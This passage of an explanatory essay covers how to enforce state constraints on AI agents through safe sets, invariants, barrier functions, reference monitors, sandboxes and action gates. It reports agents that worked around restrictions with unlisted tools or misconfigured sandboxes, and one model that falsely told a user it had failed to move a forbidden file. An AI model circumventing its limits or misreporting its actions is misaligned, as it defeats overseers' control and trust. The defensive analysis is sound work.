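- **Speed**. If the aircraft goes too fast, the computers raise the nose to slow it down.

A pilot can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there, and the computers will still stop the angle of attack from exceeding its maximum. A list of forbidden stick movements would have been little use, because the same pull can be harmless at one moment and cause a stall at another. The protection also lets the pilot pull as hard as possible to avoid a mountain without judging where the stall begins.

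### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost these protections over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system then rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections. The system was designed to respond this way. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two copilots were at the controls.

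Within seconds, one of the pilots said that they had lost the speed readings and that the aircraft was in "alternate law", the reduced mode. The pilot flying had made nose-up inputs, and the nose rose past ten degrees. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), France's accident investigators listed both the inconsistent speed readings and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

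The ice blocked the pitot probes, which are used to measure airspeed, but not the vanes that measure angle of attack. The computers still removed the limit on angle of attack along with the other limits, because it depended on air data that they had flagged as unreliable. Having three pitot probes protects an aircraft if one breaks, but much less if ice affects all three at once.

The stall warning remained, but it had a similar weakness. The computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could raise the measured speed enough to start the warning again.

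Continuing to enforce limits can also be dangerous when sensors fail. In two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings. Designers who impose a state constraint also have to decide whether the controller should keep enforcing it when the system's state is uncertain, and both choices have led to deaths.

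### What a software environment lacks

These methods were practical for reactors and aircraft because both have few important variables, well-understood physics, and sensors separate from the controller. Software environments generally lack the first two, and have the third only if someone builds it.

Six functions are enough to choose a response for a reactor. A company's computers hold millions of files, permissions and running programs, any of which might matter, and no one has a short list of functions that covers every way the company's data can be in a dangerous condition. An analyst can pick a few variables, as the accounts agent's company did, but has no equivalent of the French engineers' energy and mass balances to show that they are enough.

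Physics also limits how a state can change. Water can't enter one part of a plant without leaving another place, and a heavy reactor vessel takes time to heat up, so instruments can often show a problem developing. In software, a file can be copied without any change to the original. Software follows exact rules, which makes single steps easier to predict than boiling water, but small changes don't reliably have small effects. For example, one changed character in a settings file can expose a whole database at once.

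A reactor operator can't change the water level by editing the gauge's records, but an agent with a shell may be able to edit the log of its own actions unless the company keeps that log where the agent can't write to it. Sensors also don't affect how ice forms, whereas an agent blocked on one route to its goal may try another.

Of the accounts agent's three constraints, the budget constraint comes closest to having the reactor's advantages, because each payment or order changes the total by a known amount and the bank keeps its own records. The customer list constraint is furthest from having those advantages, since no gauge shows how many copies of the list exist or who has read them.

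## How a state constraint determines which actions are unsafe

When a company limits a project's spending to $5,000, it doesn't name any particular purchase, but the limit determines which purchases its accounts agent can safely make. To work out which ones, the company also needs to know the current state and how each action would change it. The budget is the easiest of the company's three constraints to work through.

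### From a safe set to unsafe actions

A transition system is a mathematical description of a process that changes in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition model, which gives the states that can follow when the agent takes each action in each state. More than one state may follow the same action, because the agent doesn't control everything. For example, an order priced in euros may cost more dollars tomorrow than today.

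The states that satisfy the constraint make up the safe set, S. If Next(*x*, *a*) stands for all the states that can follow action *a* in state *x*, then:

> Action *a* is unsafe in state *x* if any state in Next(*x*, *a*) lies outside S.

An action is unsafe if any of its possible outcomes violates the constraint, however unlikely that outcome is. This matches the worst-case conditions in STPA's definition of a hazard. In practice, analysts have to leave some remote outcomes out of the model, because otherwise almost every action would count as unsafe.

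Suppose the accounts agent has paid $600 of its outstanding orders since the earlier example. The project has now spent $3,800 and committed $900. The total is still $4,700, which leaves $300. All prices are in dollars, so the limit can stay at $5,000 without a margin for exchange rates. The agent considers three actions:

| Action | Money spent afterwards | Spent plus committed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $400 for goods already on order | $4,200 | $4,700 |
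| Order a $250 desk, payable next month | $3,800 | $4,950 |
| Sign a binding six-month subscription at $80 a month, with the first month payable now | $3,880 | $5,180 |

All three would pass a check on money spent. The subscription is unsafe because it adds $480 of obligations when only $300 is left. The company's finished constraint from earlier would also have allowed it, because it included only the next renewal of each subscription, for a total of $4,780. That wording works for a subscription the company can cancel before each renewal, but a binding contract commits it to all six payments from the start.

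The unsafe control actions in STPA fit the same definition. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, writes each as four items: the controller, the action, whether the controller provides it, and the context. In one example, a train door controller provides the "open doors" command while the train is moving. The context lists variables and their values, so it describes the state, though coarsely ("moving" covers every speed above zero).

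An unsafe control action is therefore one entry in the table of states and actions that S defines, or a block of entries if the context covers several states. STPA analysts fill in this table row by row, but a state constraint defines the whole table at once, including the rows for actions nobody has listed.

An action can be unsafe even in a harmless context, because the hazard is in the outcome. Thomas gives the example of the main steam valve in a nuclear plant. Closing the valve when nothing is leaking is unsafe because it shuts down the reactor for no reason. If a steam generator tube has ruptured, closing it is the right response, as long as other systems provide enough cooling.

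A program can do much of the row-by-row work. It takes lists of the hazards, controllers, actions, variables and values, and generates every combination, so engineers only have to cross out the harmless ones. The program could cross those out too if it had a complete and accurate model of every component, but Thomas points out that engineers typically have no such model early in a design. Deriving unsafe actions from a state constraint requires much the same model.

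### Why checking single steps is enough

Suppose a process starts in S, and every step it can take from a state in S leads to another state in S. It then never leaves S, no matter how many steps it takes. A course text from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) calls this the Invariant Principle. The proof, which MIT course slides set out in full, is by induction on the number of steps:

1. After zero steps, the process is in its starting state, which is in S.
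2. Suppose every route of *n* steps ends in S, and take any route of *n* + 1 steps. Its first *n* steps end in S by assumption. The last step therefore starts in S, so it also ends in S.
3. It follows that routes of every length end in S.

The main advantage of constraining states is that the proof covers every route the agent could take, even though each check covers only the next step. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ routes of twenty steps, far too many for anyone to review. The proof does not depend on why the agent chose a route, so it holds for a careless agent and for one that is trying to get around a rule.

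The proof requires every step to keep the process in S, including steps the agent doesn't take. If a colleague can charge a $400 train ticket to the project without a check, the company can't be sure of staying within its budget, however carefully it checks the agent.

The steps must also be small enough that a violation can't begin and end within one step. A shell script could make the customer list public, wait two seconds and make it private again. If the company treats the whole script as one step, the states before and after it both satisfy the constraint, even though a stranger could have downloaded the list in between.

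### The cost of a transition model

The company no longer has to list the dangerous actions, but it needs to know Next(*x*, *a*) for every action the agent might take. This is simple arithmetic for a payment tool, but for a shell it means predicting the effects of arbitrary programs, which is no easier than sorting those programs into safe and dangerous ones.

The company can avoid most of this work by modelling what the agent is able to change rather than each command. If the agent's account has no permission to write to the ledger, and no means of getting it, then no command the agent runs will change the ledger. Where the company can't rule out an effect, it can assume the worst, such as that a payment will incur the highest possible bank fee, but the agent will then sometimes have to forgo a harmless action. Some systems for language-model agents instead predict or simulate the result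 of each action before allowing it.

An incomplete model is dangerous because every check can pass while the real process leaves S. If the company's model assumes that emails have no financial effect, the budget check will miss a binding promise like the one about the twenty chairs. The induction proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't cover the real company, whose emails can create debts.

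### When a safe state is already too late

Some states satisfy a constraint but make it impossible to keep satisfying it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on mobile robots, illustrates this with a robot that is driving towards a wall and must not hit it. If the robot's speed is *v* and its maximum deceleration is *u*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*u*) to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres. A robot moving at this speed 1.5 metres from the wall still satisfies the constraint, but it will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as it can.

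The safe set S is therefore often too large to use for approving actions. Control engineers look for a smaller set inside it that the controller can always stay in. A set C is controlled invariant if, from every state in C, the controller has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in C. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Yang and Ozay, 2020) uses a version in which the controller must choose its action before it knows the disturbance, so the action has to work for every possible disturbance.

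If two sets are controlled invariant, so is their union, because every state still has the action that worked before. Combining all such sets inside S gives the largest controlled invariant set, written here as S\*. Liu and colleagues describe the standard way to compute it:

1. Start with all the states in S.
2. Remove every state from which no action is sure to keep the process in the current set.
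3. Repeat, because each removal can leave other states without a safe action. Stop when a round removes nothing.

The states left after *k* rounds are those from which the controller can stay in S for at least *k* more steps. From any state outside S\*, unfavorable outcomes can cause a violation within a finite number of steps, whatever the controller does.

For the budget, suppose S caps only the money spent, at $5,000, and the company can't cancel its commitments. After signing the subscription, the project has spent $3,880 and owes $1,300. If the $900 of earlier orders falls due within a month, the money spent reaches $4,860 after one month, $4,940 after two and $5,020 after three. With one round per month, this state is removed in the third round.

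S\* consists of exactly those states in which money spent plus money committed is at most $5,000. From any such state, the agent can stay within the limit by ordering nothing more, since paying a bill only moves money from "committed" to "spent". From any other state, the bills already owed will push spending over the limit. Counting commitments therefore follows from the limit on spending itself.

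Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem with vehicles, where a command takes effect only after a delay. They mainly control a prediction of where the vehicle will be once the pending commands have taken effect, because the alternative, adding all the pending commands to the state, quickly makes the calculation too large. "Spent plus committed" is the same kind of prediction, of how much the company will have spent once it has paid every outstanding bill.

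An agent's gate should therefore test whether an action keeps the process in S\*, not just in S. The same induction proof works for S\*, and the agent always has at least one permitted action. A gate that tests only S can approve one action after another until the process reaches a state where every action, including waiting, is unsafe.

Thomas finds such dead ends in STPA tables by searching for contexts where providing a command and not providing it are both hazardous. In the steam valve tables, seven of the sixteen contexts meet this condition, and all seven combine a leak or rupture with inadequate cooling from other systems. The tables cover only one valve, so some other action might still help. Thomas says that a program can detect these conflicts but usually can't resolve them, and that the best solutions tend to be design changes.

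### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A gate based on S\* lets the agent go right up to the limit in one step. Engineers can make the approach more gradual with a barrier function, *h*, a number that is zero or more inside the permitted set and negative outside it. For the budget, *h* can be the money left after commitments, which is currently $300. The barrier condition for a process that changes in steps is:

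> *h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

The designer chooses γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, at least $150 must remain after the next step, so the agent can spend at most $150 in that step. The $250 desk is no longer allowed, although it fits the budget. If the agent spends the maximum each time, the limits for the following two steps are $75 and $37.50. The money left never drops below zero, because half of a non-negative number is also non-negative.

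*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to industrial machines. At γ = 1, the formula only keeps the process inside the permitted set. As γ approaches zero, it prevents almost any movement towards the boundary. The paper recommends lower values of γ when measurements are noisy or the equipment responds slowly. A version of the filter for an electric motor took at most 28 microseconds to check each command, well within the 150 available.

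The formula also gives a rule for recovery. If the project is $200 over budget, *h* is −200, and with γ = 0.5 the next value must be at least −100. The agent must therefore cut the overrun by at least half at each step, which it can do if it has enough orders to cancel.

A barrier function probably helps an accounts agent less than it helps a motor, because the motor's steps come at fixed intervals while the agent decides when to act. The agent could split a $250 purchase into orders of $150, $75 and $25 and place them all within a minute, and each order would satisfy the condition. The company could prevent this by comparing the balance at the end of each day with the balance at the start. The agent could then spend at most half of the remaining money before an accountant next checked the balance. But the balance can still shrink towards zero over several days, so the company would still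 need a fixed margin for measurement errors.

Setting *h* to "$5,000 minus money spent" would not work, because a project that has spent $4,900 and has $300 of bills due this week cannot satisfy the condition. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) explains that a valid barrier function can only certify states inside S\*. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) adds that it generally certifies only some of them, so the agent has to forgo some actions that would have been safe.

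### Hazards from doing nothing

Suppose the company adds a fourth constraint, that the newest backup of its files must never be more than 24 hours old. The agent can violate this by doing nothing, since a backup gets older by itself. A gate that checks proposed actions never detects the violation, because there is no action to check. The subscription that renews overnight is a similar case.

The transition system can represent this if the state includes the age of the backup and waiting counts as an action whose outcome is an older backup. Waiting is then unsafe in some states, and in those states somebody has to act. Thomas handles inaction with a separate function that is true whenever a hazard results from *not* providing a command. Not opening the train's doors, for example, is hazardous if the train has stopped during an emergency, or is at a platform with someone caught in the doorway.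 The software's requirements must include every command for which this function is true and exclude the commands that are hazardous to give.

The largest controlled invariant set shows how early the agent has to act. If a backup takes two hours, the agent must start the next one before the current one is 22 hours old. At 23 hours with no new backup running, the constraint still holds, but the agent can no longer prevent a violation. If one attempt might fail, and the agent would only find out at the end, it has to start by 20 hours to leave time for a second attempt. If any number of attempts in a row might fail, no starting time is safe, and S\* is empty. The company would then have to accept a small risk or find a more reliable backup system.

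Constraints that the agent can meet separately may also be impossible to meet together. Suppose each daily backup costs $10 and the project has 30 days left, so the backups will use all of the remaining $300. If the agent buys the $250 desk today, both constraints still hold this evening, but the remaining $50 will pay for only five backups. On the sixth day, the agent must either exceed the budget or skip a backup. The company therefore has to compute S\* for all its constraints at once, because checking each one separately would approve the desk.

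The company needs something other than the gate to track the time, such as a scheduled job that starts the backup even if the agent doesn't. The gate must also not block that job, because rejecting the backup for costing $10 would cause the hazard the job is meant to prevent.

### Too many states to compute

The procedure for finding S\* is simple, but it requires checking every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists call this state explosion. The train door example has four variables with two values each, so it has 16 contexts. Thomas can merge these into six rows, since the other variables don't matter once the train is moving. But if a company has 50 accounts and 1,000 files, and each account either can or can't read each file, there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements of read access alone.

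Control engineers face the same problem with far fewer variables, because theirs are continuous. The classic method divides each variable into a grid. With 100 values per variable, four variables give 10⁸ grid points and ten give 10²⁰. Wabersich and colleagues say this method is practical only for fewer than six variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* handles 13 variables by training neural networks without a grid, but it tests the resulting barrier functions in simulation instead of proving them correct.

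*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents a method that avoids computing the whole set. It starts with a small region known to be safe and a fixed fallback policy for returning to it, and allows only actions after which the fallback would still work. The method had no safety violations in tests with up to ten state variables, including a simulated drone. It relies on an accurate model of how the system moves, and it may reject actions that a better fallback would have made safe.

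This approach seems well suited to software agents. For the budget, the fallback is to order nothing more and pay what is due, which works in exactly the states where spending plus commitments is within the limit. For a database, the fallback might be to restore last night's copy, which works as long as the copy is intact and nothing irreversible has happened since. Either way, the company only has to work out what the fallback would do from one state, instead of examining every plan from every state.

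### Access rights that nobody can predict

Access rights pose a deeper problem than the number of states. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether an access right could ever spread to someone who doesn't have it. In their model, the state is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, user or program. Each cell lists the rights that its row has over its column. A command tests for certain rights and, if they are present, can add or delete rights, or create or destroy users and files. A right "leaks" when a command puts it in a cell where it was absent.

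The proof uses these commands to build a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape. Each user in the table represents one square of the tape, and users' rights over themselves record the symbols on the tape and the state of the machine. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. One right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine in general whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can determine in general whether the right will leak.

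If no command can create users or files, an algorithm can always answer the question, though it probably needs exponential time. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems aren't very realistic. Even creating a file takes two operations in their model of Unix, one to make the file and one to record its owner.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. They repaired the first, which was in the proof for single-operation commands. The second concerned whether a right to one particular file can leak, which they showed is also undecidable. The accounts agent's company faces this kind of question when it asks whether any outsider could ever gain permission to read the customer list.

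The result rules out a general method for deciding whether any given system is safe, but the company may still be able to prove that its own system is. Harrison and colleagues also note that it is easy to check whether a particular command leaks a right from the current state. The undecidable question is what unlimited sequences of commands could do. If a gate checks every command that changes access rights and rejects those that would let an outsider read the list, the induction proof guarantees that no outsider ever gets that right, without anyone having to answer the undecidable question.

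The gate must check what happens during a command as well as the final state. In the 1976 definition, a right has leaked even if the same command later deletes it, so the script that makes the list public for two seconds causes a leak. But the model tracks only rights, not the contents of files. If the agent copies the customer list into a new file and lets an outsider read the copy, the right to read the original does not leak.

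## Enforcing the constraint at the protected resource

A check on the agent's commands has to work out what each command will do. The company can avoid most of that work by putting the check on the file it wants to protect, such as last year's ledger. Every way the accounts agent could change the ledger eventually requires a program to request a write to that file, and the operating system can deny the request. Nobody has to list the possible routes, because they all end in the same kind of request.

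### Limits built into files, databases and accounts

File permissions are the oldest example. The operating system records which accounts may read or write each file, and checks that record when a program tries to open the file. If only the finance manager's account may write to the ledger, any attempt to write to it from the agent's account fails. The agent needs its own account for this to work, because the operating system can't distinguish it from the finance manager if they share one. On Unix-like systems, the right to delete or replace a file also depends on the folder that contains it. An agent that can write to the folder could delete a read-only ledger and put a different file there under the same name, so the company has to protect the folder too.

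A read-only mount goes further. It connects a whole storage area to a machine so that no program on that machine can write to it, even one running under the finance manager's account. The file server should enforce this, since an administrator on the agent's machine could otherwise reconnect the storage with writing enabled. A read-only mount suits a closed year's ledger but not the agent's working folder.

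The company's order database can enforce the budget rule with an integrity constraint, which is a condition stored with the data. The database rejects any change that would make the condition false. Most databases check these conditions one row at a time, so they can't directly require that hundreds of separate orders add up to no more than $5,000. The usual solution is to keep a running total in the project's row, have the database update it whenever anyone records an order, and put the constraint on that row. If the total is $4,700, the database accepts an order for a $250 desk and rejects the $480 subscription.

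The database also handles two orders that arrive at the same moment. Suppose $300 is left and the orders are for $200 and $250. A program that reads the total and then places the order could approve both. The database makes the second order wait until it has recorded the first, then rejects the second.

However, an integrity constraint protects only the record of orders. If the agent agrees to a purchase by email and records nothing, the database has no change to reject. The company's earlier decision to be bound only by numbered purchase orders helps, but only if the database issues the numbers.

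A prepaid card puts the limit at the bank, which declines any payment above the balance. But this caps only money spent. Of the $1,200 the project has not yet spent, the company owes $900 for existing orders, so it should keep that amount in an account that pays only those orders and put the other $300 on the card. Even then, a declined payment doesn't cancel a contract, so the company would still owe six months of a subscription that the card couldn't cover.

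One advantage of capping the account is that the cap applies to everyone who uses it, as the induction argument for staying in a safe set requires. If a colleague needs to buy a $400 train ticket with the same card, the bank declines that too.

Deletion protection is a setting on many cloud databases that blocks every request to delete the database until someone turns the setting off. It mainly guards against mistakes. If the agent's account can turn it off, the agent can still delete the database with two requests instead of one. The setting also usually doesn't stop anyone from emptying the tables. For backups, a retention lock is stronger because the storage service refuses to delete or overwrite a copy before a fixed date, and in its strictest form the lock applies to administrators too.

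To protect the customer list, the company can isolate the agent's machine from the network, or let it connect only through a proxy, a program that forwards traffic to approved destinations. It can also turn off public links for the whole file service, which would have stopped the colleague who made a shared folder public. But the agent has to email suppliers, so it needs at least one way to send text out. The best protection is probably to deny the agent's account read access to the list, since the agent can pay invoices and chase receipts without it.

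### The reference monitor

More than fifty years ago, computer scientists worked out what such a check needs. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those users could write and run any program they liked, as an agent with a shell can. A barrier around the machine is no defence against either, because both are already legitimate users.

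The report recommends a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can remove the protection.
2. Every access must go through it. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism, and the other two requirements apply to them as well.
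3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time had a gap in its memory protection. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but a program had to ask the operating system to read from or write to a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to verify as a reference monitor itself, and testers had already broken into it.

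Anderson did not think testing could show that a system is secure. Testers who break in have found a flaw, but if they fail, the system's security is unknown. The current US catalogue of security controls still repeats the three requirements almost word for word, in the entry reproduced by myctrl.tools' *AC-25 Reference Monitor*.

The accounts agent's protections meet these requirements to different degrees. The prepaid card does well on the first two, since the bank holds the balance where the agent can't edit it and must approve every card payment. File permissions fail the first requirement if the agent has an administrator's account, because it can then change them. The order database fails the second if anyone can commit the company to an order without going through it.

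Modern operating systems do badly on the third requirement. The Linux kernel, the part that enforces file permissions, has tens of millions of lines of code. One response is to run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so that a flaw in that operating system doesn't by itself expose the real machine. Anderson's panel proposed investigating this design as one of two ways to build a secure system.

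### Sandboxes for coding agents

A coding agent often runs on a developer's computer under the developer's account, so ordinary file permissions would let it do anything the developer can do. A sandbox gives the agent's programs a second, narrower set of permissions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default and can write only to the active workspace, which includes the current folder and some temporary directories. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces these limits on the developer's machine. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's settings. Keeping the settings read-only serves Anderson's first requirement, since an agent that could rewrite them might loosen its limits for the next session.

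OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system that lets users mark each path as "read", "write" or "deny". Commands can't create, modify, rename or delete files in a path marked "read". This setting is a condition on the folder and covers every program a command might start. Codex refuses to run a command if the computer can't enforce the chosen policy, at least on the platforms where the documentation describes this case. For its own staff, OpenAI requires a sandbox, blocks unwanted network destinations, and requires human or automatic approval for unfamiliar ones.

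Cursor also confines terminal commands to the workspace and blocks unauthorised network activity by default. The default macOS profile described in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* restricts writes to the project folder but allows broad reading and network access. That would protect a ledger stored elsewhere on the machine, but it would do little to keep the customer list private, because the agent could read the list and send it out. Users can choose stricter profiles.

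A sandbox's coverage matters as much as its rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code restricts only shell commands. The agent's file tools, hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) and MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to outside tools through a common standard) all run directly on the machine. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends running the whole process inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program.

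Codex's permission profiles have a similar limit. They apply to local commands, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have their own controls. For the accounts agent, a sandbox around the shell could protect the ledger but not the budget, because the agent spends money through a payment tool. A sandbox also doesn't change what the agent sends to its AI provider. Claude Code sends the files it reads to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

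Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find sandboxes that people had set up wrongly, and models had made use of the mistakes, though without compromising any outside system. These results are encouraging about the mechanism, and they suggest that a company should worry first about its own configuration. But Anderson's point about testers applies here, because a search that finds no escape can't show that none is possible, especially for stronger models.

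### One rule written in two ways

Most rules for agents still apply to actions. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) found that 69.0–98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands failed to fully block what they were meant to block. In the cases Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

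Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, tested how much the way a rule is written matters. They gave agents a standard set of file tools and access to a folder containing an invented customer file. A user asked the agent to put the file into a subfolder whose contents an outside vendor collected every night, although the organisation's policy forbade putting it there. One version of the rule stopped only a single tool from writing to that subfolder, while the other stopped every tool from writing to it. The researchers ran each version 20 times with each of three small OpenAI models and checked the disk to see where the file was.

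| Model | Rule on one tool | Rule on every tool able to write there |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| gpt-6-luna | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total runs in which the file reached the folder | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

In 21 of the 30 failures, the agent used a tool that the rule did not mention. It never tried the blocked tool, so it never received a refusal. The narrow rule could therefore fail even with an agent that would have obeyed any refusal. In one of these runs, gpt-6-luna put the file in the folder and then told the user it had been unable to, which is a good reason to check the disk instead of the agent's report.

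In at least 30 of the 60 runs under the broader rule, the agents kept trying with a different tool, and the rule stopped them each time. These are low-cost models, and stronger ones might respect the policy more often or be better at finding alternatives. The broader rule's result depends much less on these differences, because the rule doesn't need the agent to cooperate.

When the policy did not apply and the usual tool had only a storage fault, the agents finished the task in 7 to 10 of every 10 runs. The rule was switched off in those runs, so they show that the agents could do the job when it was allowed, but they do not measure how often the broader rule would block harmless work by mistake.

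### Where the list comes back

The broader rule is close to a state constraint in its purpose ("no customer data in the vendor's folder"), but the researchers enforced it with a list of tools. As Lian and colleagues point out, it held only because the list was complete. That was possible because the file server had a small, fixed set of tools. If someone later adds a tool that can write to the folder and forgets to update the rule, the agent can put customer data there again. An agent with a shell would have too many ways to do this for any list to cover.

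The company could have enforced the rule at the folder. If the file server ran under an account without write permission for the vendor's folder, the operating system would block the write whichever tool the agent used, including tools created later. The company would have to list the accounts that can write there, but that list is short and the operating system can print it.

Enforcing the constraint at the resource works less well when the resource can be copied. Every route to the ledger leads to one file, whereas each copy of the customer list is a separate file with its own permissions. The company could keep the list in a database that answers queries about individual customers and never releases the whole list, but an agent with enough time could still assemble it from the answers unless the database also limits how many queries it answers.

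A sandbox can also rely on a list. Anthropic's separate sandbox program for Claude Code automatically protects certain sensitive files within a project. On macOS, it checks the rule whenever a program tries to write, so the protection extends to files and nested projects that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files once, at launch, and doesn't cover anything created later. Users of both versions have the same rule in mind, but only the macOS version enforces it as a condition that holds throughout the session. Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

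Lian and colleagues tried another way to make a refusal cover more than one tool. The host, the program that runs the agent, recorded each effect it refused and rejected every later call that would produce the same effect. They tested this separately, using simulated tools, four models and 43 scenarios, such as making a storage area public or paying a large sum without a second approver. The record stopped all repeats, and agents recovered from ordinary faults almost as often with it (81% of runs) as without it (83%).

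The perfect score follows from the design, because the researchers wrote a separate check for each scenario to recognise the forbidden effect. A company that wanted to keep a record of refusals would need a way to recognise effects in general, as would a gate that predicts what an action will do. The record also does nothing until the first refusal, so it would not have caught the agents that went straight to a tool no rule covered.

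### People and programs with wider permissions

Permissions on a resource control which accounts can change it, but they don't show who requested a change. Suppose the company's accounting software can write to last year's ledger, and the agent can ask the software for corrections. When the agent asks for one, the operating system allows the write because the software's account has permission. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, since it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The operating system on Anderson's Honeywell computer had the same weakness when it handled devices for users' programs.

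The request can also be indirect. OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps and startup files written inside a sandbox may later run outside it when another tool or user executes them. If a nightly job runs a script from the agent's folder under the finance manager's account, the agent has some of the finance manager's permissions, even though no permission table records this.

Anderson's second requirement suggests how to deal with this. A program that can bypass the check on the agent's behalf is part of the security mechanism, so it must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The company should look for every program that takes instructions from the agent and holds permissions the agent lacks. This again produces a list, which can be long on an ordinary office network, but it grows with the number of installed programs rather than the number of commands an agent can write.

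The company can then limit what each of these programs can do. The accounting software doesn't need to write to a ledger for a closed year, so the company can remove that permission. The payment tool needs access to money, but it doesn't need to let the agent choose the amount or the recipient. If the tool accepts only the number of an open order and takes the amount and supplier from the order database, the agent can use it only to pay what the company already owes.

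Passwords and access keys need similar care, because most systems accept a key from whoever presents it. An agent that finds an administrator's key in a settings file has the administrator's permissions until somebody cancels the key. In cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's token for the code-hosting service GitHub outside the sandbox, and a proxy issues the session more limited credentials. OpenAI makes secrets available to Codex's cloud environments only during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Keeping a key outside the sandbox helps only if the program that holds it also limits what the agent can request, because otherwise the agent can get that program to use the key for it.

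People are harder to restrict than programs. The agent could email the finance manager saying the auditors have corrected an entry, and the manager could make the change in good faith. Neither the sandbox nor the file permissions would stop this, since the manager is allowed to edit the ledger. The company can require the auditors to confirm any correction directly, and it can keep the approved fingerprint where neither the agent nor the finance manager can change it. If anyone then changed the ledger, it would no longer match the fingerprint, though the fingerprint would not prevent the edit.

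## Checking each proposed action against the state it would produce

A company can't build a constraint into every resource its agent uses. It doesn't control a supplier's website, and its rented booking software may accept any request with the right fields filled in. It can instead put a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate receives each action the agent proposes and handles it in four steps:

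1. Read the current state, *x*.
2. Use a transition model to work out Next(*x*, *a*), the states that could follow the proposed action *a*.
3. Test whether all of those states are in the permitted set. This should be S\*, which leaves out states where a violation has become unavoidable.
4. If they are, carry out the action. If not, reject it and give the agent a reason, or substitute a different action that passes the test.

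Suppose the accounts agent's project has spent or committed $4,700 of its $5,000, and the agent proposes an order for two monitors at $140 each, plus $35 for delivery. The gate reads the total from the order database, adds $315 and gets $5,015. It rejects the order and reports to the agent that the project would be $15 over its limit. The agent can then propose collecting the monitors from the shop. This would bring the total to $4,980, so the gate allows it.

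A gate that substitutes actions might have ordered one monitor instead. That would stay within the budget but might be useless to someone who needs two. A gate needs information about the task as well as the constraint to choose a good substitute.

Splitting a large purchase into small ones doesn't get past this gate, because each order raises the total used in the next check. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a gate against agents that tried to split up a forbidden money transfer. No attacks succeeded, no actions were wrongly rejected, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The paper's guarantee holds only if no action can bypass the gate and each action's formal description matches what the action does.

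### Shields in reinforcement learning

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and may try dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for automatically building a "shield" from a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold or in what order things must happen. The shield monitors the program's actions and prevents those that would break the requirement. In most of the paper's experiments, the program also learned better with the shield than without it.

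*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a shield can replace a bad action with a safe one, such as a right turn. A shield should also interfere as little as possible. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), it intervenes only if a violation would otherwise be certain.

A shield doesn't need access to the learner's internals, so it suits a company that rents a commercial AI model and can't inspect it. But it does need at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe in which states. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main drawback of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state.

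### Gates on an airline's booking tools

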